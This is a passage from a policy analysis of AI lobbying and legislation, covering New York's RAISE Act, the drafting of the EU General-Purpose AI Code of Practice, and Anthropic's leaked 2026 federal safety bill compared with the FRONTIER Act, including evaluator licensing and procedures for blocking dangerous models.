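Still, the outlet is right that New York copied most of the substance of California's law. Gluck compared the two laws clause by clause and found the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident identical, and the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports nearly identical. Gounardes confirmed to the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach, and said, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that".

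The copying let developers' influence in one state carry over to another. Companies and trade groups had spent the summer of 2025 pressing California's legislators to narrow SB 53. When Hochul adopted the result, they got the same narrowing in New York without winning each argument again. Even a company that never mentioned stolen model weights to anyone in Albany would have benefited from the weaker clause.

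### Why the governor wanted it

Hochul objected in her signing memo that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In a statement on the December signing, reported by Government Technology, she also defended the agreed version, saying that building on California's framework created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind.

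The complaint about specificity has some merit. Much of the June bill depended on words like "reasonable" and "appropriate", and a developer deciding whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk" would have had to guess how the attorney general interpreted them. That supports clarifying the release ban, or perhaps dropping it. It doesn't explain the rest of her proposal, since a deadline of 72 hours is as specific as one of 15 days, and $10 million is as specific as $1 million.

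Consistency explains much more, since it's a reason to copy everything. A company operating in both states can write one framework and one kind of transparency report. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment for this reason, and Samuels argued that it would "help create a de facto national standard", according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. The argument had some force at the time because President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

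Two states can have compatible laws without having equally weak ones. A developer that reports near-misses to New York can still meet California's rule, though it has to file some extra reports. An exact copy of California's law would have added little beyond a second attorney general able to punish violations, because developers already have to publish their frameworks in California and anyone in New York can read them. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between "signing this bill and a veto".

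Critics said the industry had bought the rewrite. Dayen described Hochul's draft as language favoured by "the same Big Tech interests that have held fundraisers for her". The sequence of events fits that explanation. AI companies and startups had been urging that RAISE should look more like SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, and the rewrite then made the two more alike. The bill was rewritten even though polling put public support for it at 84 per cent and 73 of the 79 letters to legislators were in favour.

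The fundraising is weaker evidence than it looks, because the bill's supporters also raised money for Hochul, nearly $250,000 at one event, and still lost most of their text. Dayen's own sources suggested that she had let the bill linger to collect donations from both sides. That would be unattractive, but it isn't the same as selling the result to one of them. Her spokesperson said, as any governor's spokesperson would, that campaign donations "have no impact on government decisions".

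Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had indicated to lawmakers that it preferred some of RAISE's language to California's, and that Governor Hochul's draft ignored these preferences. If so, Hochul went further than a lobby that had helped her raise money was asking. Tech:NYC declined to comment. The sources were unhappy with the draft and had a reason to make Hochul look extreme, and Tech:NYC had said publicly that it wanted the bill closer to California's. Both accounts can be true, since the group could want the bill closer to California's overall and still prefer some of RAISE's clauses.

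The loudest opponents, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked for a veto, but the bill became law. The companies that had asked for California's text did much better, but the governor had her own reasons to want it. Another Democratic governor had already signed it, and large developers had said they could accept it. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations. He is credible when he says that her office insisted on the text, because saying so meant admitting that he had lost the argument. He is less reliable on why it insisted, since blaming investors was easier than defending a deal he had accepted. Investor pressure plausibly helped, but no public evidence shows that it was decisive.

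### The campaign against Bores

Leading the Future may have influenced the rewrite by putting pressure on Hochul. In November 2025 it announced that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress, and he used the announcement to raise money. If the fund's backers were scared of regulators who understood their business, he said, "they are telling on themselves", according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025). The first ad, in December, claimed that RAISE would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. Because the primary was more than six months away, some people suspected that the ad was aimed at Hochul, who was up for re-election in 2026. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that it had worked, saying, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her."

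The fund says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Bores warned that the fund's spending would deter other lawmakers from trying to regulate the industry. If he is right, the effect will be very hard to measure, because it will consist of bills that lawmakers decide not to introduce.

However, Brown and colleagues reported a week before the June 2026 primary that pro-Bores groups with some Anthropic funding had outspent the fund, and that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million. A year earlier, Anthropic's Clark had complained that Bores's bill was too broad.

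## Who wrote the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI?

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before anyone had worked out what its duties for general-purpose AI models would involve. The Act requires providers (companies that put a model on the EU market) to document their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough or who should run them.

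EU lawmakers left such questions to a voluntary Code of Practice. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, traces this choice to a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023. According to the investigation, negotiators severely weakened most of the binding duties for these models and moved important protections into the Code. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the Code as a way to help companies comply while other bodies develop technical standards.

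### What a signature is worth

A provider that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. A provider that refuses must prove compliance in some other way. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the European Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. The Act also lets the Commission take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

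Signing the Code doesn't give a company a complete defence. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns clients that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code also can't add to the law. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a memo by another law firm, quotes the Code's stated purpose as helping providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". This gave companies their standard objection during the drafting, since they could argue that anything they disliked went beyond the Act.

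The Commission also wanted signatures, because a voluntary code does little if the main companies ignore it. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without those companies, so they would get "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some in the EU had made Big Tech's signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which let companies use the prospect of not signing to dilute the text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit.

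Meta threatened early on not to sign the Code. Nemitz and Oueslati write that it announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that its top lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes. The condition matters because a company that might still sign can ask for concessions in return, while drafters have no reason to concede anything to a company that has ruled out signing. Google also cast doubt on its participation. Within about a week of the two companies' criticism, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

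The Commission was in a stronger position than this suggests. It could approve the Code through a legal act that gave it general validity across the EU, or write common rules itself if the Code was late or inadequate, and companies that refused to sign would still have to obey the Act. But using those powers would have meant a fight with American companies while the American government was backing them. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the Act.

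### Who could talk to the drafters

The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. Most were academics. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Rishi Bommasani, who was also the lead author of the California report that Senator Wiener drew on for SB 53. They divided the work among four groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Companies did not write the Code themselves, so they had to influence it by persuading the chairs or by pressing the Commission and national governments, which would have to approve it.

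Nearly 400 organisations took part in drafting the code. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but only providers could attend the separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory says that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported list of invitees to those workshops. The 15 included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

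In the large meetings, everyone else had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where other participants voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, though they could react with emojis. The deadline to apply for a speaking slot sometimes passed before the organisers had shared the document under discussion. Participants had no full list of who else was taking part, so Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

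By late March 2025 the providers had reached their fourth round of workshops. Civil society groups got one, after the third draft came out. One participant said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. The European Commission had said the AI Office was "ensuring transparency" into the provider workshops, but sources told the investigators that other participants never received the minutes.

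The investigators relied on interviews with insiders, some anonymous, and on lobbying papers they had obtained. They quoted mainly people from civil society and writers' groups, interviewed no chair or company, and finished before the final Code existed. These limits cast more doubt on their conclusion that the companies "successfully" weakened the text than on their account of the meetings, which hundreds of participants could have contradicted.

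One of their sources, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, was more forgiving and thought the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", since the Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all. There were also practical reasons to meet providers separately, because they would have to carry out the tests and might explain a security weakness to a small group but not to a thousand strangers. That would justify private technical sessions, but not withholding the minutes of the other meetings.

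Companies could also lobby through national governments, because a board of member states' representatives had a say in approving the Code. German law makes lobbyists file many of their position papers in a public register. One entry, Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), shows that Google's German subsidiary sent papers on the Code to the economics, digital and finance ministries and to members of parliament. One paper, 102 pages long, went to the economics ministry on 15 January 2025. Participants' comments on the second draft were due the same day, according to the feedback form in COMMUNIA's *Second Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2025). The organisers had given participants almost four weeks to comment, including Christmas and New Year.

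### What providers asked for, and what the drafts did

The German register also details what several providers asked for. The most detailed request is *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a confidential joint paper by a group of model providers. Google's subsidiary sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft appeared. Microsoft's German subsidiary filed a shorter paper on the second draft and another on the third, as Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) records. The table follows five provisions from the second draft to the final text.

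| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | What providers asked for | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment by outside experts | Required | Make it optional | Still required before and after release | Required, unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model or the provider can't find a qualified evaluator |
| Large-scale discrimination | On the mandatory list of systemic risks | Take it off | Moved to a list of risks to consider | Not a named systemic risk, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights |
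| Harmful manipulation | On the mandatory list | Make it optional (Microsoft, after the third draft) | On the mandatory list | On the mandatory list |
| Public disclosure about systemic risk | Publication, with sensitive parts redacted | Cut it back | Publication where needed to assess or reduce the risk | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Copyright checks on other people's datasets | "Due diligence" | Remove | "Reasonable efforts" to get information | Removed |

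The companies agreed most clearly about outside assessment. In its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google told the German finance ministry that compulsory third-party assessments could expose its intellectual property and create bottlenecks. The joint paper went further and said outside assessment should be optional, and encouraged only if a provider both lacked the expertise and could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. It said evaluators should reach the model only through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and should have no right to publish their results. It called "white-box" access, which lets an evaluator examine a model's internal workings, a "red line".

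Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* contains the best argument against requiring external testing. Microsoft pointed out that a recital of the Act, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, allows either internal or external testing. It added that the science of evaluation was young and that few outsiders were qualified. But the recital doesn't establish that internal testing is always enough, and a company that tests its own model has a reason not to look too hard for problems.

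The chairs kept the requirement despite objections. After the third draft, Elias Papadopoulos of the lobby group DOT Europe complained to Euronews (2025) that it "unfortunately remains", and it stayed in the final text, though with exceptions that soften it. If qualified evaluators are as scarce as Microsoft argued, providers may often be able to use the exception for failing to find one. The exception for models that add no risk resembles a condition in the joint paper, but the chairs may have thought of it first, since the providers put the condition in quotation marks, apparently because they had taken it from the draft.

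### How discrimination came off the list

The campaigners' best evidence of influence is a change to the list of systemic risks that every signatory with a powerful enough model must assess. The first draft, in November 2024, and the second both listed large-scale discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, to make it optional. The third draft made it optional, requiring providers to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

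The timing is consistent with this, and many other participants wanted the opposite. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

But the joint paper weakens the case, because in it the providers supported their request by citing an open question "raised by the Chairs" on the feedback form for the second draft. The chairs were therefore already considering whether to remove discrimination before the providers wrote the paper. A company might have prompted the question at an earlier workshop, but nobody has published evidence of that. The providers plausibly helped to settle a question that the chairs had raised, which is less than the investigators claim when they write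 that the tech giants "got their way".

The investigators took the identical wording as proof that two rivals had coordinated their positions on minute details. They had coordinated, but the joint paper is openly presented as shared feedback from several companies. A sentence about "overly detailed technical documentation expectations" appears word for word in both the joint paper and Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. The companies were probably working from a common text, so their papers should count as one request from a group, not as several companies reaching the same view independently.

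Both sides could cite the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and the providers argued that discrimination depends mostly on how somebody uses a model, for example to screen job applicants. But the same definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. The final Code moved partway back towards the critics' position. It names four systemic risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation) and also requires providers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

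After the chairs dropped discrimination from the mandatory list, Microsoft tried to get harmful manipulation removed too, but the chairs refused. Microsoft's April paper reused the joint paper's argument about discrimination almost word for word, including the claim that the risk was "especially difficult to measure at the model" level. Six weeks earlier, the joint paper had welcomed the chairs' narrower definition of manipulation.

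### Disclosure and copyright

Providers had more success on public disclosure. The second draft already let them redact sensitive information, but the joint paper questioned the practical benefit of publishing some of the rest, and Google called the requirements "excessive". Under the final Code, a provider with a systemic-risk model publishes only summaries of its safety framework and model reports, and only if necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office still receives the full documents. There was a good reason for some secrecy, because a published account of how a model's safeguards failed could help an attacker. But independent researchers can't check most of what a company tells the regulator.

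CAIDP, a civil society group that took part in three of the working groups, complained that the third draft required providers to disclose only their contact details and left any meaningful information optional. The complaint is fair about public disclosure, but providers also had to give technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on their models, the two audiences for which the Act requires it.

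Copyright was the most disputed issue. An employee of a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The second draft would have required providers to carry out due diligence on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft argued that this reversed the burden of proof by making them show they had complied before anyone had accused them of anything. Pfister Fetz said the burden fell on writers, who have no access to the training data: "they never asked, and now we have to prove they used it".

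The third draft reduced the due diligence requirement to reasonable efforts, and the final Code dropped it. This is the clearest case of providers getting what they had asked for. The joint paper had also questioned the value of a contact point for copyright complaints, but the final Code requires one.

Microsoft also wanted to limit incident reports to confirmed serious incidents. The third draft covered "near-misses", events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The final Code mentions them only as supporting information in a report on a serious incident. Even so, it gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, whereas California and New York require a report only after somebody is hurt.

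The changes between the second and third drafts were more substantial than the chairs suggested, because moving a risk from a mandatory list to an optional one changes what a company has to do. The chairs presented the changes as mostly editorial. In the explanation that Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces, they wrote that they had focused on "streamlining the structure of the Code", clarifying it, adding essential details and simplifying it.

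### The Commission's consultants

The AI Office paid consultants to help run the process: the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while working on the Code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services and whose partners include Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All the largest technology companies were paying members of CEPS.

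Insiders told the investigators that the consultants managed communications, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising matters most here because a busy chair may depend on summaries when a thousand people comment on a long draft. Whoever writes a summary can make an objection look common or marginal, though nobody has shown that the consultants did this.

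In May 2025, the two campaign groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued the Commission should have rejected any contractor with a vested commercial interest. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had already warned about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market they advised on. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem even if they were legal. Wavestone would not tell the investigators which tasks it had performed, and the other two organisations did not respond. The Ombudsman doesn't appear to have published a ruling on the complaint.

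### Behind closed doors, April to July 2025

Participants sent their last comments at the end of March 2025. The chairs then worked on the final text in private for more than three months, and ordinary participants had no further draft to comment on.

Some companies still had access to officials. In late May, Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met Werner Stengg, a member of Virkkunen's staff, and asked for a code that was "as simple as possible", according to minutes described in *US tech giants ask European Commission for simplest possible AI code* (Kroet, 2025). On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati alleged that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text".

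The minutes support the claim about meetings. Nemitz and Oueslati offered no document or named witness for the claim about early access to the text, although Nemitz's long career in the Commission makes it more likely that he had good sources. If they are right, early access was a bigger advantage than the workshops. A company that can read an almost final text knows which clauses are still open and can focus its lobbying on them, while everyone else is still debating a draft from March.

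The companies don't seem to have dictated the late changes to the Code. The chairs dropped the copyright checks and the separate reporting of near-misses, as providers wanted, but they kept outside assessment and harmful manipulation in the Code and strengthened its treatment of fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, a member of parliament who helped negotiate the Act, met the AI Office in March and told Fortune (2025) afterwards that he hoped officials would reverse the changes he disliked. He got part of what he wanted, so the companies' critics had some influence too.

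Kroet reports that the European Commission denied that technology companies had enjoyed more access than others. Taken literally, the denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers attended dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". It would have been easier to defend a narrower denial, that this extra access led to favourable treatment. The changes to the text are mixed enough to leave open whether it did.

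### Who signed

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the legal duties it covers took effect. Industry groups had said for months that its requirements were too burdensome. After the third draft, the lobby group CCIA objected to "burdensome external risk assessments", and twelve European digital associations called the draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step, as Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported.

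The trade groups' reactions to the final text were less uniform. CCIA's European office still called it disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) said that the drafters had simplified the Code and moved it closer to the Act, but that its testing duties were extensive and vague and its paperwork too heavy. BSA (2025), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, welcomed the better protection of trade secrets. Continued complaints may be part of the bargaining, as with California's trade groups, so BSA's praise is more informative than the criticism. Küsters, a critic on the other side, had warned in the spring that the Code might merely legitimise what companies already did (*Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*).

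| Company | Decision | Stated reservations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Amazon, IBM | Signed the whole Code | Varied |
| Google | Signed the whole Code | Possible departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation |
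| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and measures beyond the Act |

Google, for example, agreed to sign reluctantly. *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, acknowledged that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals but remained concerned that the Act and the Code would slow the development of AI in Europe. The company accepted the compulsory outside assessment that it had opposed since at least February. We can't tell from its public statements whether it was bluffing when it cast doubt on signing or whether the chairs conceded enough on other points to persuade it.

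xAI could sign in part because the drafters had divided the Code into three chapters. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta must do so for everything. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *A week after Meta turned it down, Google agrees to sign*.

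The Code survived Meta's refusal to sign, despite some participants' fears, because the other leading American developers signed. The threat of refusal probably had most of its effect earlier, while the chairs were still writing and nobody knew how many companies would follow Meta.

Within weeks, OpenAI asked California to treat signing the Code as compliance with the state's own law.

### Applying and changing the Code

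The AI Office spent the first year helping signatories comply, and agreed not to treat them as in breach if they had not fully carried out their commitments at once. Its enforcement powers over new models began in August 2026, and its powers over models already on the market follow a year later, according to Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Signatories also have a continuing role in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where they can discuss how to apply the Code and comment on its guidance. The civil society groups that commented on the drafts are not members. Much of the Code depends on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so companies that help interpret them can influence what it requires without changing its text. This influence would be much harder to trace than a request to delete a clause.

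A dispute about energy use shows how hard it is for anyone else to get the text changed. The Act requires providers to keep information on their models' energy consumption up to date, but the Code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. In their joint paper, the providers had complained that several energy duties in the second draft went beyond the Act. A member of the European Parliament asked the Commission to bring the Code back into line with the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate.

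The member then complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). This case is separate from the complaint about the consultants. Anjinho asked the Commission to explain why it believed it had no power to assess individual parts of the Code. If the Commission is right, it can accept a clause that falls short of the Act or reject the whole Code, but it can't correct the clause.

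## What happens when developers draft the bill themselves?

Companies lobbied in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels to change texts that other people had written. In 2026 Anthropic drafted its own federal AI safety bill and showed it privately to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Four days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic, long seen as the developer that promoted safety, "found itself on the defensive".

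The draft grew out of Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals published in June. In it, the company asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models and said it was time to move beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation of AI", as Quartz (2026) reported. It also said state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposals. Congress was then negotiating a deal that would trade preemption for online safety legislation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described the framework as Anthropic's attempt to set the terms of a debate that was moving fast and "largely without its input".

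### From the evaluator to the courtroom

Under the October draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would check developers' models and safety practices for catastrophic risk. Developers could pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

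To block the model, the department would then have to petition a federal court, and a judge in Washington, D.C. would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The judge could prohibit the model's release or use only if the threat was foreseeable and imminent, came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Those thresholds come from California law.

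Hashim points out two further hurdles. The department would have to make its own detailed case about the risk, separate from anything the evaluator had said, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to either. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Suppose an evaluator finds on a Monday that a model's safeguards no longer stop it from helping people make a dangerous pathogen. The evaluator could wait until Thursday to tell the department. The department's lawyers and scientists would have to build a case that mass casualties were imminent. A judge with no special training in biology or AI would decide whether they were right and weigh their case against the disruption to everyone using the model for ordinary work. The model could stay in use until the judge ordered otherwise.

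### The bill already before Congress

Congress already had a bill on the same subject when Politico published Anthropic's. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like Anthropic's bill, the FRONTIER Act relies on outside evaluators and the Commerce Department.

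The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer counts as "large" if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and pay an auditor each year to check that they had done so. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed evaluator.

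The auditor would check whether the company kept its own promises, while the licensed evaluator would judge, at least every six months, whether those promises were good enough. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. California's law requires neither check.

The bill would also define a critical safety incident to include any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, whether or not anyone is hurt. California's 2025 definition left out such incidents when nobody was hurt, and New York copied that omission.

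The sponsors said little about who had shaped these provisions. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters says the June discussion draft became a better bill "thanks to input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates". He doesn't mention developers, who may have had little to do with the changes. But even if they had contributed, a congressman announcing an AI safety bill would have little reason to credit them.

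| Subject | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming an evaluator | Register with Commerce and self-certify | Get a licence by showing independence from the industry and an adequate plan for assessments |
| Who hires the evaluator | The developer | The developer |
| Evaluator's warning of imminent risk | To Commerce within 72 hours | To Commerce within 72 hours |
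| Power to write detailed rules | No power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks, evaluators and assessments |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| The court's part | Decides before the model is blocked, without deference | Reviews the final order afterwards, and can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful |
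| Harm that justifies blocking | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and imminent | The same |
| Other federal officials | Barred from suspending a model | Barred from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State law | Overrides rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

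Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act have more in common than the reaction to the draft suggested. Both set a threshold of 50 deaths for blocking a model, so an objection that this is too high applies to both. Both would also override state rules on the same three subjects. The Act came out almost three months before anyone outside Congress saw Anthropic's draft, so the company may have taken the list of subjects from the legislators, whereas people usually fear that legislators will copy from a company.

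Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, thought parts of it improved on the FRONTIER Act. The draft had good provisions on security at AI companies. It also dealt with containment failures, in which a model escapes the environment meant to hold it, and with the risks of automated AI research, in which models build their successors. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to describe how they secure their model weights, but it doesn't mention automated research. Developers see these problems before anyone else does, so one would expect a company's drafting to be most useful here.

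### Who checks the evaluators?

Critics objected first to how easily someone could become an evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on paying for a particular result wouldn't prevent this, because every evaluator would know that a developer that disliked its questions could hire another the following year.

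Under both bills, the developer would choose and pay its evaluator. The difference is that the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to revoke the evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the evaluator a reason to put its doubts in writing.

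The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would have limited power. A very large developer could owe up to $1 million a day for denying its evaluator access or not filing a required response, but the bill sets no fine for precautions the evaluator considers inadequate. Short of an imminent catastrophe, the main pressure on the developer would be having to publish the evaluator's report, with redactions. The bill also shields licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct, which gives them less reason to be thorough.

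Weak evaluators would do more damage under Anthropic's draft because its blocking procedure depends on them. The department can't go to court over a danger that nobody has reported to it, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

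### Who can switch a model off?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce impose a provisional order on a developer before hearing its objections. The developer must comply at once and has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must rule on that request within 30 days. The provisional order lapses after 45 days unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

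A court couldn't review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. In the meantime, the Secretary or an officer the Secretary appointed would conduct the hearing. The bill does limit the Secretary, who must normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, must notify Congress within three days, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But a Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could take its main product off the market for six weeks on a preliminary finding.

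Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this, because when it published its framework in June, it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a supply-chain risk. Hashim describes the draft as clearly the work of a company trying to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. He means this as a criticism, but it is also a fair argument for involving a judge. A vindictive official would have the same power that a careful one would use to stop a biological attack, and Congress can't know who will hold the office in five years.

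Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, made roughly this case after the leak, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes at length. Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. He conceded that too strict a standard would make the power useless in a real emergency.

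Mowshowitz rejected the comparison. He argued that workplace and chemical accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace safety the government can obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thought the government should take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. In his view it already did this in practice, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and he cited its handling of Anthropic's model Fable 5. He argued that a formal procedure with a quick route to court would be better for everyone, including the companies.

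Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noticed that it required the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. This is less one-sided than it sounds, because the department would first have to prove an imminent catastrophe, which the judge would be unlikely to overlook when weighing the factors. Still, all the listed factors favour the developer, and a judge who follows the text closely will give them more weight than unlisted ones.

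Calvin's other, more serious objection was that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting frontier models. It would stop other federal officials from suspending a model, and stop state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk. Cimino replied that the draft left the government's other national security authorities and its export controls in place. Those would make up for some of the lost federal power but none of the lost state power.

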